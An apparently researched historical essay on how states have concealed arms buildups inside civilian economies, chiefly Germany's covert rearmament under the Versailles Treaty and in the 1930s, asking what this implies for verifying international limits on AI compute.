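# How states have hidden arms and industrial buildups inside civilian economies, and whether an AI buildup could be hidden

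## What it means to hide a buildup inside a civilian economy

In the mid-1930s the German airline Lufthansa flew the Heinkel He 111 as a ten-passenger airliner with a smoking lounge. The lounge filled the space the designers wanted for a bomb bay, and the bomber version went into mass production soon after Germany announced in 1935 that it had an air force.

States have often built up military strength behind civilian firms, budgets and buildings, sometimes to get around a treaty and sometimes to keep rivals from reacting in time. The method depends on dual-use technology, meaning equipment, plants or skills that serve both civilian and military ends. An airliner is one example, and a fermenter that can grow either a vaccine strain or anthrax is another.

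A cover is the civilian explanation a government or firm gives for a site, company, purchase or budget that serves a hidden purpose. Good cover is mostly true. Lufthansa did carry passengers in the He 111, and the cover was false only about the purpose of the lounge, which occupied space designed for bombs.

Mobilisation capacity is civilian plant that a state designs or holds in reserve so that it can switch quickly to weapons production. Accusing a state of having it is awkward, because there is no weapon to find until the switch. Dispersal means splitting production among many smaller sites so that none is conspicuous or decisive. It requires duplicated machinery and more transport, and involves more people who know a little about the work.

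Material accounting is one tool that can expose a hidden buildup without requiring outsiders to recognise a disguised site. It compares what a state made or imported with what inspectors can find, so that a gap shows something is missing. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states that have renounced nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check those accounts on site. The system's weak point is its reliance on these declarations. Its early version concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although all of the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Baker finds no known major failure in the strengthened version that followed, but a programme that nobody ever found would not be in the statistics. The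 history of covert buildups in general has the same gap, because historians can only describe the ones that were discovered.

### Existence, size, purpose and progress

A state can hide four different things about a buildup, and it usually hides some of them better than others.

- Existence: in the 1920s Germany trained military pilots at a secret base in the Soviet Union, out of reach of the inspectors who were enforcing the Versailles Treaty.
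- Size: in 1936 Germany's published budget came to about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret one came to more than three billion.
- Purpose: the Soviet Union developed biological weapons inside what was, on paper, part of its pharmaceutical industry.
- Progress: some of the fighters that Germany paraded over foreign observers' heads in 1935 did not yet have suitable weapons.

The fighters show that a state can conceal weakness as well as strength. Germany had hidden its strength for years, and when it began hiding weakness instead, rivals that had underestimated it started to overestimate it.

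Each of the four also takes different evidence to uncover. A photograph or a single defector may be enough to establish that a plant exists. Determining size requires counting, and determining purpose or progress usually requires someone who has been inside. A senior American official made roughly this point about nuclear plants in 1967, saying that governments could often locate them from outside but could seldom tell what went on in them without inspection.

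### Why ordinary growth makes good cover

A new plant or a jump in electricity use attracts less attention in a fast-growing industry, where such things happen every month, than in a stagnant one, where somebody will eventually ask about it.

AI chips are an extreme case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or roughly 25 percent a quarter. A diversion of 5 percent of one quarter's sales would be about a fifth as large as the normal increase to the next quarter. The growth is also uneven. The computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that the chip company Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so even a large jump in one supplier's figures can have an innocent explanation.

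Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why covert sites are hard to identify among civilian ones. Suppose an intelligence agency is watching 1,000 large industrial sites and thinks that 20 of them, or 2 percent, belong to a covert weapons programme. It then learns of a sign, perhaps an unusually heavy power connection, that 80 percent of covert sites and 20 percent of ordinary sites show. A covert site is four times as likely to show the sign, but ordinary sites are so much more numerous that 196 of them will show it, compared with 16 covert ones. The chance that a site with the sign is covert is therefore 16 in 212, or about 7.5 percent. If the agency treated all 212 as weapons sites, 196 would be false alarms.

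If a sign is as common in normal business as in a hidden buildup, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 2 percent, however suspicious the sign looks.

More signs help if they are independent of each other. A second one of the same strength would bring the probability to about 25 percent, and a third to about 57 percent. But signs tend to appear together. Any big data centre has a heavy power connection, large cooling units and a guarded fence, so an analyst who has seen the first learns little from the other two.

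In this example, growth in the civilian industry makes detection harder in two ways. As more ordinary firms build the same kind of thing, the multiplier falls towards 1. The pool of innocent sites also grows. With the same 20 covert sites among 2,000, the starting probability is 1 percent, and a sign that multiplies the odds by four raises it only to about 3.9 percent. These figures are invented. Real agencies seldom know the starting probability even roughly, so two analysts who agree about every photograph can still reach different conclusions if they started from different guesses.

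### Why states rarely let each other look

Inspectors could get better evidence by going inside, but whether a state will allow that depends partly on the technology, as Vaynman and Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They rated 24 arms technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and therefore how much else an inspector would see while checking on it.

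Civilian ships are everywhere, but heavy guns and armour make warships easy to recognise, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without any inspections. Nuclear technology is harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Outsiders therefore need to look closely, but governments could let inspectors in without showing them much beyond the nuclear industry. Arms control is hardest where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, because outsiders then need close inspection and the inspected state has the most to lose by allowing it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, in part because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to limit military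 AI to face the same problem.

The evidence for this worst case is fairly thin, since only five technologies fall into it. One of the five, biotechnology, did get a treaty, though one with serious verification problems. The military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, missiles and space rockets had become easy to distinguish, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

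The inspected state's side of the problem is the subject of a formal model by Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state could arm in secret and another is watching. Without inspections, the two can strike a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the first state would gain by having the weapons instead of suffering the punishment for cheating, λ is the chance that one period's work succeeds, k is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the future. S, on the left, is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the most the watcher can offer as a reward for honesty. The bracket is the chance that cheating is exposed, either because the work succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or because it fails and the watcher detects the attempt. The chance of detecting a failed attempt is τ.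 If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the chance of exposure from 28 to 82 percent.

Inspections raise τ, which should make a deal easier. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it, which improves the watcher's prospects in a war and worsens the other side's. Where this effect is large, no level of access works, because any inspection intrusive enough to reassure the watcher is too dangerous for the state being watched.

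Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq matters most for judging suspicious behaviour. On their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow it, a motive it would have had even without weapons to protect. Britain resisted inspections between the wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. If innocent states also refuse inspections, a refusal is a much weaker sign of guilt than it looks, and its multiplier in the Bayes example may not be far above 1.

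The model assumes that the watcher can miss real cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. That seems reasonable for battleships, but false alarms are a large part of the difficulty in a dual-use industry, and adding them to the model would presumably make deals rarer still.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the state that keeps it, because a weapon does not deter rivals who have never heard of it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, conclude that states are more likely to show a secret capability when they could replace it with another and when the rival would struggle to counter it. Long gave the main example in a podcast interview, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because tracking gave it a warning of major war that it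 could hardly get elsewhere and it expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily if they learned of it. The Soviets did learn of it, from a spy ring in the US Navy, and moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability, and they discussed it openly in Congress because they had become confident that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quiet submarines.

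A state can reveal a military capability and still hide the details. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States in the 1980s apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) similarly recommends revealing what a weapon can do but keeping the technical data secret. He adds that a weapon kept wholly secret may perform badly because its crews never practise with it under realistic conditions. A government can therefore have good reasons to admit that a buildup exists, or even to boast about its size, while hiding how far the work has progressed.

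Rivals who suspect a hidden buildup may attack without conclusive evidence, according to the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014). When rivals can see a military investment clearly, the threat of preventive war (a war to stop a state before it grows stronger) deters the investment, and peace holds. When they can't see it, a state may be tempted to finish the work in secret and present the new balance of power as a fait accompli. Rivals know this and may attack to prevent it.

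The Bayes example illustrates how little evidence that could take. Suppose a government believes that a successful secret programme would do it twenty times as much harm as a war to prevent it. If it simply compares expected harms, attacking is the better choice at any probability above 5 percent. A 2 percent suspicion isn't enough, but a single sign that is four times as likely if the programme exists raises the probability to 7.5 percent, even though the odds are still about 12 to 1 that the target is innocent. This calculation is crude, since it assumes that the attack would work and that the government counts only its own losses, but it suggests why secrecy can be dangerous even for a state that is concealing very little.

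### The hardware in an AI buildup

A state hiding an AI buildup would mainly have to hide compute, the processing power of AI chips. Developers use compute to train models (produce them from large amounts of data) and then to run them for users. The chips sit in data centres, buildings full of networked computers with their own power and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips to this unit using their peak 8-bit operations per second.

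One H100 draws roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. To estimate a site's demand, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by a further factor for cooling and other building overheads. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 13 megawatts per 10,000. Newer chips need less power for the same compute. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the most power-hungry AI supercomputer at 13 megawatts in January 2019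 and about 300 megawatts in March 2025.

A data centre's tenant is the organisation that uses its chips, and someone else often owns the building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore counts the compute a company uses separately from the compute it owns. An undeclared site is a data centre whose owner hides its existence, or the AI hardware inside it, from other states or inspectors. The hidden hardware can be inside a known building, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes design checks to make sure that a known data centre has no hidden rooms with more chips in them.

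## Germany under the Versailles Treaty, 1919 to 1933

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000. Article 160, in the text that the French Senate publishes, limited the army to seven infantry and three cavalry divisions and allowed it only to keep order at home and control the frontiers. Article 173 ended conscription, and Article 198 banned any military or naval air force. Ordinary soldiers had to sign on for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, which stopped Germany from building up a trained reserve by passing young men through the ranks quickly.

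The treaty also banned tanks and poison gas and confined arms manufacture to a few Allied-approved factories. It fixed ammunition stocks at 1,500 rounds for each smaller gun and 500 for each larger one. Article 178 forbade any preparation for mobilisation, so a German officer broke the treaty merely by listing factories that could make shells.

The navy could keep 15,000 men, six old battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats, but no submarines. New armoured ships could displace no more than 10,000 tons. According to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, German designers got around the tonnage limit with the "pocket battleship", which saved so much weight through electric welding and other methods that its striking power was comparable to a battleship's. Germany built these ships openly. They somewhat exceeded the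 limit, but most of their advantage came from the quality of their design, which the treaty did not regulate.

### The inspectors

The Allies set up three bodies to enforce the treaty's military terms, one each for the army, the navy and the air. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, had its headquarters in Berlin and sent officers to barracks, depots and factories across the country. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, and the conversion of arms plants to civilian work. Barton Whaley's *Covert German Rearmament* (1984), one of the standard accounts, counts more than 800 inspections over six weeks in September and October 1924.

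However, the inspectors could seldom arrive unannounced. The Allies had let the German defence ministry form a liaison group, the Army Peace Commission. This shocked its commander, General August von Cramon, who had expected the inspectors to go wherever they liked without warning. His staff used their position to obstruct the inspectors, and people at the sites often knew in advance that they were coming. The inspectors also had to chase rumours, including one about baby carriages that could supposedly be reassembled into machine guns.

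Inspection stopped altogether for a while after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923 to extract unpaid reparations. When Chancellor Wilhelm Marx agreed the next year to let it resume, Time reported three conditions: the inspectors would wait a month for public anger to subside, begin with the factories, and leave the general inventory of armaments as late as possible. The last condition was probably the most useful to Germany, because inspectors who found a half-empty depot would have no inventory to check it against.

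### Design offices abroad

The inspectors had no authority outside Germany, and some of what they were looking for had already left the country. Anthony Fokker, the Dutch manufacturer of the D.VII, a fighter the Allies had specifically named in the armistice, hid aircraft in barns in the German countryside. He then sent them to the Netherlands by train, under tarpaulins and rigging that disguised their outlines. He smuggled out about 120 D.VIIs and 400 engines. He left a few airframes for the inspectors to find, because finding none would have made them suspicious.

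Fokker was mainly saving his own business, but the submarine builders had a longer plan. In 1922 three German shipbuilding firms, including Krupp's Germania yard, set up a Dutch company in The Hague called the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (Engineering Office for Shipbuilding), or IvS. It had no shipyard. It sold submarine designs to navies that could lawfully build them, and German engineers and former U-boat officers helped with construction and sea trials. A Rotterdam yard built two boats to IvS plans for Turkey in the late 1920s. A yard in Cádiz launched a larger one in 1930, and a yard in Turku, Finland, launched a small one in 1933. These last two became the models for the first two types of U-boat in Hitler's navy.

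IvS was a real firm whose customers paid part of the cost of keeping German designers in practice. A visitor to its office would have found drawings of submarines for Turkey.

Gun makers did much the same by buying into foreign companies. In 1921 Krupp acquired about a third of the shares of Bofors, a Swedish arms firm, and Krupp's engineers could then continue work in Sweden that the treaty forbade in Essen. In 1929 Rheinmetall, another big German arms firm, took over a factory at Solothurn in Switzerland, where it developed and sold automatic weapons, including a machine gun that led to the German army's standard model of the later 1930s. A part-owner has an ordinary reason to send engineers to a factory and receive technical reports from it, so outsiders had little to notice.

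None of this gave the German army a stock of guns, or the navy a single submarine.

### Bases in Soviet Russia

Flying and gunnery need more space than a drawing office can provide. The historian Ian Ona Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024), traces the search for that space to General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the Reichswehr (the German armed forces of the Weimar years) from 1920 to 1926. Seeckt and the Bolsheviks, who had just lost a war against Poland, both wanted to see it destroyed. The Bolsheviks also needed foreign capital and engineers. In 1921 the Reichswehr set up a secret liaison office, Special Group Russia, to find German firms that would move forbidden production to Soviet Russia.

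The legal arrangement was the concession, a contract that let a foreign company lease and manage a Soviet mine, farm or factory and share the profits with the state. Over twelve years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concession or technical aid agreements with German firms. Many of these firms would have done business in Russia anyway, since Germany and Russia had been each other's largest trading partners before the war.

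Seeckt hoped that the factories would one day supply the German army in a war with France, but this part of the plan mostly failed. In March 1922 the Reichswehr began funding an aircraft plant at Fili, just outside Moscow, run by the German manufacturer Junkers, and a chemical weapons complex near Samara called Bersol. Fili became one of the most productive aircraft factories in the Soviet Union, but it fell short of both sides' expectations and Junkers lost a lot of money on it. Most of the other ventures failed too, because of economic conditions in Russia after the civil war, according to Johnson's earlier article *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks, 2016).

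The joint bases, where the aim was to train people and test equipment, worked better.

The first was an airfield at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres southeast of Moscow. Some accounts date the agreement to 1922, but according to Johnson, the Soviet air force invited German pilots there in 1924 and leased the base to Germany in 1925. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk at some point. Serving officers left the army on paper before they went. The base had its own customs office, which kept shipments away from the usual points of entry, where they might be seen. Aircraft flew in as mail planes.

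At Lipetsk, the Germans first flew Fokker biplanes and later brought prototypes. Johnson's 2016 article reports that all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent designs there for testing, while his 2024 paper reports contracts with six. In return, the Soviet air force could study whatever the Germans brought and train its own men alongside them.

In August 1926 the German and Soviet armies signed a contract for joint research on gas warfare. German chemists travelled to Podosinki, a site on the edge of Moscow, as employees of a Society for Agricultural Products, and tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Some of the runs were too inaccurate for a site so close to the city, and the work moved to a larger, purpose-built site in the Saratov region, code-named Tomka. The experiments convinced the Reichswehr's leaders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning, and cost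 much less than building a gas industry would have.

The tank school, Kama, was at Kazan, 800 kilometres east of Moscow. Johnson dates its opening to 1927, though regular teaching began only in 1929, and he counts more than 200 German and Soviet students over several summer courses. Its tanks were called "tractors". Daimler-Benz, Krupp and Rheinmetall each built two "large tractors" at the end of the 1920s, and Krupp and Rheinmetall followed with two "light tractors" each. The large tractor carried a 75-millimetre gun in a turret. The name could hide the tanks in letters, invoices and budgets, but anyone who saw one would have known what it was, which was one reason to drive them at Kazan.

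The Germans and Soviets borrowed tank features from each other at Kama. A Soviet report credits the school with the Krupp suspension on one Soviet tank and with welded hulls, gun sights and optical instruments on several others. The Germans took the three-man turret from a Soviet design. It left the commander free to command and raised the rate of fire.

### Pilots, money and factory lists at home

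The RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe* quotes Seeckt's order of May 1920, which told the disbanding Flying Corps that it was "not dead, its spirit lives on". Seeckt kept an air staff inside the defence ministry under the name Army Command Inspectorate of Weapons Schools. It placed 120 former army and navy pilots with the airline Lufthansa, which began flying in 1926, and with "advertising squadrons" whose aircraft promoted commercial products. New pilots trained at a Commercial Flying School, which opened publicly in 1922, and some went on to Lipetsk for military training. Gliding clubs, whose engineless aircraft were obviously not weapons, brought in younger people. From 1920, gliding enthusiasts met every summer for contests on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in central Germany.

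The Allies relaxed the rules on German aviation step by step, because it was hard to justify denying Germany mail planes, air shows or sport flying. The Paris Air Agreement of 1926 let German firms build high-performance aircraft to compete in shows and set speed records. Designers could then work openly on the engines and airframes that a fighter would need, and only the weapons had to be fitted elsewhere.

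Each year the chancellor's office and the defence ministry funded secret rearmament by asking parliament for more money than they needed under dull headings such as parts and labour, then diverting the surplus. The army also used front companies. One was the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen (Society for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises). *Russo-German Military Collaboration, 1922-1933* (Sunderland, 1961) links both it and a "Wirtschaftskontor" (business office) to the dealings with the Soviet Union. After the inspectors left, a secret "blue" budget gave the aviation office 10 million reichsmarks for airfields and other facilities in parts of the country where foreign military attachés were unlikely to travel. In 1932 the defence ministry classified its lists of officers for the first time. The lists contained more officers than the treaty allowed.

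The factory surveys left the least evidence. From the mid-1920s, army staff officers, partly through a front organisation called the Statistical Society, asked industrial firms what they could produce in a war and how soon. The resulting mobilisation capacity existed only on paper, and nothing changed in the factories. Johnson writes that by 1932 the army had plans to grow quickly from ten divisions to 21 and was increasingly ready to mobilise industry to support them.

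### How the secrets came out

In 1924, inspectors found enough violations for the Allies to announce in January 1925 that troops would stay in the Cologne area past the treaty's withdrawal date. But the Allies also used the occupation to bargain with Germany. The troops began to leave at the end of 1925, once the Locarno agreements had settled Germany's western borders, although Germany had met only some of the disarmament demands.

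The discoveries that people remember came from inside, and lost money was behind both of them.

Hugo Junkers, who felt the army had left him with the losses from Fili, gave details of the Russian programme to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* ran the story under a headline about munitions shipped from Russia to Germany. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, the Social Democrat who had proclaimed the republic in 1918, attacked the army's dealings with Moscow in a speech to the Reichstag. The next day the government lost a vote of no confidence and fell.

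The newspaper story and the speech had almost no effect abroad. On 12 December 1926, between the two, the former Allies agreed with Germany to withdraw the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, and it left on 31 January 1927. Britain had pressed for the withdrawal. In its final report, the commission concluded that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", and that Germany had spent seven years deceiving the commission's inspectors.

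The second scandal concerned a large secret fund that Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the German navy's sea transport department, had controlled since 1923. He spent part of it on submarine work abroad, a seaplane company called Severa, and fast motorboats, which he developed under cover of a yacht-harbour business at Travemünde on the Baltic. He also put millions into commercial ventures, including a bank and the film producer Phoebus. Phoebus got into serious financial trouble in 1927, and in August the journalist Kurt Wenkel reported in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that the navy had been propping it up. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, resigned in January 1928, and Admiral Hans Zenker, the head of the navy, left office later that year. The public seems to have been angrier about the wasted money than about the boats.

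Neither affair stopped the work for long. Johnson describes a short "political pause" after the *Guardian* story and further revelations in early 1928, then renewed and growing cooperation with the Soviet Union, approved by both Stalin and Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister. Lipetsk expanded most after the scandal. The cabinet also took more direct responsibility for the secret budget, and a special branch of the national audit office checked the spending, which made a repeat of Phoebus less likely.

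Historians disagree about how much the civilian government knew before 1926. According to Johnson, the army hid its Russian work from its own ministers as well as from the Allies, and the government that fell was largely ignorant of it. *Stresemann and the Rearmament of Germany* (1954) draws on Stresemann's papers, and in it Hans Gatzke concludes that the foreign minister knew about a good deal of the secret rearmament and helped to protect it. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since Stresemann could know things that most of his colleagues didn't, and the later approval that Johnson describes fits Gatzke's account. German denials were hard for foreign diplomats to judge because some were sincere, made by ministers who didn't know about sites such as Lipetsk.

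### Why Britain and France did not act

After December 1926 foreign governments could not plausibly claim ignorance of the Russian connection. Warnings about Germany's arms had appeared earlier, including an October 1924 article on German disarmament in the *Quarterly Review* by J. H. Morgan, a British officer who had served on the control commission. In 1932 a British writer published a book on the secret understanding between the German and Soviet armies. The *Manchester Guardian*, which had broken the story six years before, reviewed the book and questioned whether the connection still existed, although Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka were all operating at the time.

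Outsiders did not know how large Germany's secret rearmament was or how far it had progressed. After the commission left, they depended on military attachés, whose travel the Germans controlled and monitored. An attaché might be sure that Germany was cheating without knowing whether it had five tanks or 500.

Better information might not have changed much. The New York Journal of Books' review of *Spying on the Reich*, a history of intelligence work against Germany, mentions good sources whose reports statesmen ignored because the reports did not suit their policy. Johnson's explanation is that Britain and France wanted different things. By 1927 the British saw Germany as a potential partner, while the French saw it as a future enemy. The two countries had been at odds since the war, and in the early 1920s British planners had reluctantly prepared for a possible war with France, which they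 called the "greatest menace to this country". France was more willing to enforce the treaty but would not do so alone, and its occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 had shown how damaging that could be. American leaders were indifferent, and British and American companies had business in both Germany and Russia.

The German case is therefore a poor test of how good the concealment was. Germany only had to keep the evidence below the level that would have forced reluctant governments to act, and in the later 1920s that level was very high. The army could not have counted on this in advance, and it feared that the Allies might use the violations as an excuse to occupy the whole country.

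### What the effort produced

By 1933 the secret programme had produced few weapons and few trained men. Lipetsk trained roughly 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers, by the usual estimate. Whaley suggests that the programme as a whole had trained enough pilots to man the air force Germany was about to build. That can only be right if the count includes men from the airline, the flying school and the advertising squadrons, many of whom had never flown a modern fighter. Weapons and Warfare puts the entire air arm of 1933 at three of these advertising squadrons.

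Germany had ten tanks, all of them the prototype "tractors", and no submarines. Johnson credits the Russian years with dozens of aircraft prototypes, but very few had gone into quantity production. The Soviet Union raised its tank output from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, partly in factories that German firms had built or equipped. In numbers of weapons, the Red Army gained far more from the cooperation than the Reichswehr did.

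The evidence supports the common judgement that covert rearmament preserved skills and designs more than it built forces. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it takes years to work out what a tank should be and who can teach others to fight in one, and Germany had done a large part of that before Hitler took office in January 1933. Within two years he had tripled the size of the army. Johnson points out that the Reichswehr also saved money by building and testing a few examples of each design instead of paying for a large force that would soon be out of date.

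His 2016 article goes further, arguing that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the Russian work, but this is harder to accept. The article traces the Panzer I, the first German tank to go into mass production, to designs tested at Kazan, yet the tank's chassis owed a great deal to a small British vehicle that Germany had bought from Vickers. The soldiers who led the expanded army also did not come mainly from the secret programmes. The treaty had allowed Germany 4,000 officers and 96,000 other men on long service, and Seeckt trained many of them to take over larger commands when the army grew. This legal core of trained soldiers was probably the most valuable military asset Germany had in 1933.

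In the early 1930s Germany still had only ten divisions, no real air force and almost no heavy artillery, and a war in 1933 would have gone badly for it. Johnson's 2024 paper describes the country in those years as rapidly approaching the military effectiveness of France and Poland, which may well be true of its training and doctrine.

Whaley identifies three periods: evasion of the inspectors up to 1926, more active rearmament from 1927 to 1935, and bluff after that. The periods reflect changes in German aims, but preparations carried over from one to the next. An intelligence officer in the mid-1930s who began his file with Hitler would have missed a decade of work preparing aircraft firms, pilots and tank designs. The most important change in 1933 was that Germany no longer had to do this work in Russia. Most of the bases there closed after one more season, once Hitler felt safe enough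 to train and test at home.

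## German rearmament comes into the open, 1933 to 1939

In the 1920s the German army had to hide only a few hundred people and a handful of prototypes at a time, and an airfield in Russia was big enough for that. Hitler wanted thousands of aircraft and an army several times the legal size, which required factories inside Germany with tens of thousands of workers. Nobody could keep the existence of such a buildup secret for long. The regime tried to obscure its size and pace for about two years, and hid its cost for another three.

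The early years were dangerous for Germany. Soon after taking office, Hitler told his generals that France would go to war in the immediate future if it had any statesmen, according to Williamson Murray in *The Luftwaffe*. The government therefore made a show of weakness. In 1933 it invented an air raid, announcing that foreign bombers, which it hinted were Soviet, had dropped leaflets on Berlin and that Germany had no means of stopping them.

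### Mefo bills

Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the Reichsbank (Germany's central bank), had to find a way of paying the arms makers that would not show in the budget. Taxes and ordinary loans could not have covered the cost anyway, as Moorhouse explains in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*. Schacht's solution was an old commercial instrument, the bill of exchange, in which a seller writes out a demand for payment at a later date and the buyer signs it. Suppose a gun maker had delivered guns worth 10 million reichsmarks:

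1. The gun maker wrote a bill for 10 million, due in three months. It addressed the bill to a company with the name Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo, and not to the army.
2. Mefo accepted the bill, which means that it signed a promise to pay. Mefo was a shell with a nominal capital of one million reichsmarks, so its signature alone was worth little, but the state guaranteed the bill.
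3. The gun maker sold the bill to its bank at a discount. At 4 percent a year, three months' interest is 1 percent, so it received 9.9 million in cash.
4. The bank could keep the bill as an investment or sell it on to the Reichsbank, which stood ready to buy.
5. When the three months were up, the holder usually renewed the bill instead of collecting the money. This could go on for years.

The army had its guns and the gun maker had been paid, but on paper the state's debt was a trade debt between two companies. Neither the budget nor the Reichsbank's published statements disclosed it.

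By 1 April 1938 Mefo had accepted about 12 billion reichsmarks of these bills. Grey Dynamics' *The Economics of War* compares this with the 19 billion of debt the government admitted to in 1938. If both figures are right, the published debt left out almost two-fifths of the total. Moorhouse puts the total cost of peacetime rearmament at more than 60 billion, with arms spending rising from 1 percent of GDP in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938. Mefo bills covered perhaps a fifth of that cost, but they were all issued while secrecy still mattered. The government stopped issuing them in April 1938 because it no longer saw a need to hide how far rearmament had gone.

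Mefo bills could not pay for imports, because foreign suppliers wanted hard currency. By the autumn of 1934, Murray writes, the German cotton industry had stocks for no more than two weeks and rubber plants for two months, and some suppliers had stopped delivering on credit. An outsider who followed German trade would have had good reason to suspect that something was using up the country's foreign exchange, even without knowing about Mefo.

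### Airliners, flying clubs and 204,100 workers

The aircraft industry employed 4,000 people in January 1933, 16,870 in 1934 and 204,100 by the autumn of 1938. *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, an appendix to the RAF's official war history, gives its output:

| Year | Combat aircraft | All aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1933 | 0 | 368 |
| 1934 | 840 | 1,968 |
| 1935 | 1,823 | 3,183 |
| 1936 | 2,530 | 5,112 |
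| 1937 | about 2,600 | 5,606 |
| 1938 | 3,350 | 5,235 |
| 1939 | 4,733 | 8,295 |

Civilian cover was plausible for most of the aircraft built in the first two years. The factories built no combat types in 1933, and more than half of their output in 1934 was still trainers, transports and other aircraft that an airline or a flying club might own. *The Semi-Secret Birth of the Luftwaffe* (Correll, 2014) describes how Hermann Göring, Hitler's aviation chief, merged the country's private flying clubs into a German Air Sports Association with himself as chairman. Pilots from the clubs later filled squadrons of the new air force. Göring's Air Ministry grew out of the civil aviation section of the Ministry of Transport, and his deputy, Erhard Milch, came from Lufthansa.

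The British air attaché in Berlin saw through the cover, and some Germans barely tried to maintain it. Purves (1966), in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*, reports that the attaché pointed out two new express mail planes to the wife of an aviation official, who replied, "Oh, those will be two of the new single-seater fighters, I suppose." In June 1933 an Air Ministry official told him that it was useless to try to keep air rearmament secret. The official took this back after Britain protested, but the attaché remained convinced that the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react.

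Mixing civil and military aircraft also led some outsiders to overestimate the threat. Britain's Air Ministry thought about 250 German civil aircraft could serve in a war. One member of Parliament put the number at 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 that July. Lord Rothermere's newspapers gave figures as high as about 2,400, a third more than the Air Ministry's estimate of the entire German civil fleet.

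The officials' own counts were much more cautious. They credited Germany with at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use at the start of 1933, and with 338 in February 1934, including 62 still under construction. These numbers are high compared with a production table that shows no combat aircraft in 1933, because the British counted any powerful aircraft with a possible use in war. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who became prime minister the next year, gave Parliament two estimates of German strength, the lower of which was 600 military aircraft. German records for that December show 584 aircraft of operational types.

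### Hitler claims parity

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was reintroducing conscription, for an army of 36 divisions. Later that month Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force was already as strong as the RAF.

Germany's air force was in fact much smaller than Britain's. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, estimates that Germany had no more than 1,000 operational aircraft at the time, while the RAF had at least 3,000 including reserves. Correll thinks Hitler was counting unarmed trainers. The official history says he more probably confused Germany's total with Britain's first line (the aircraft in regular squadrons, without reserves), though it does not rule out a lie.

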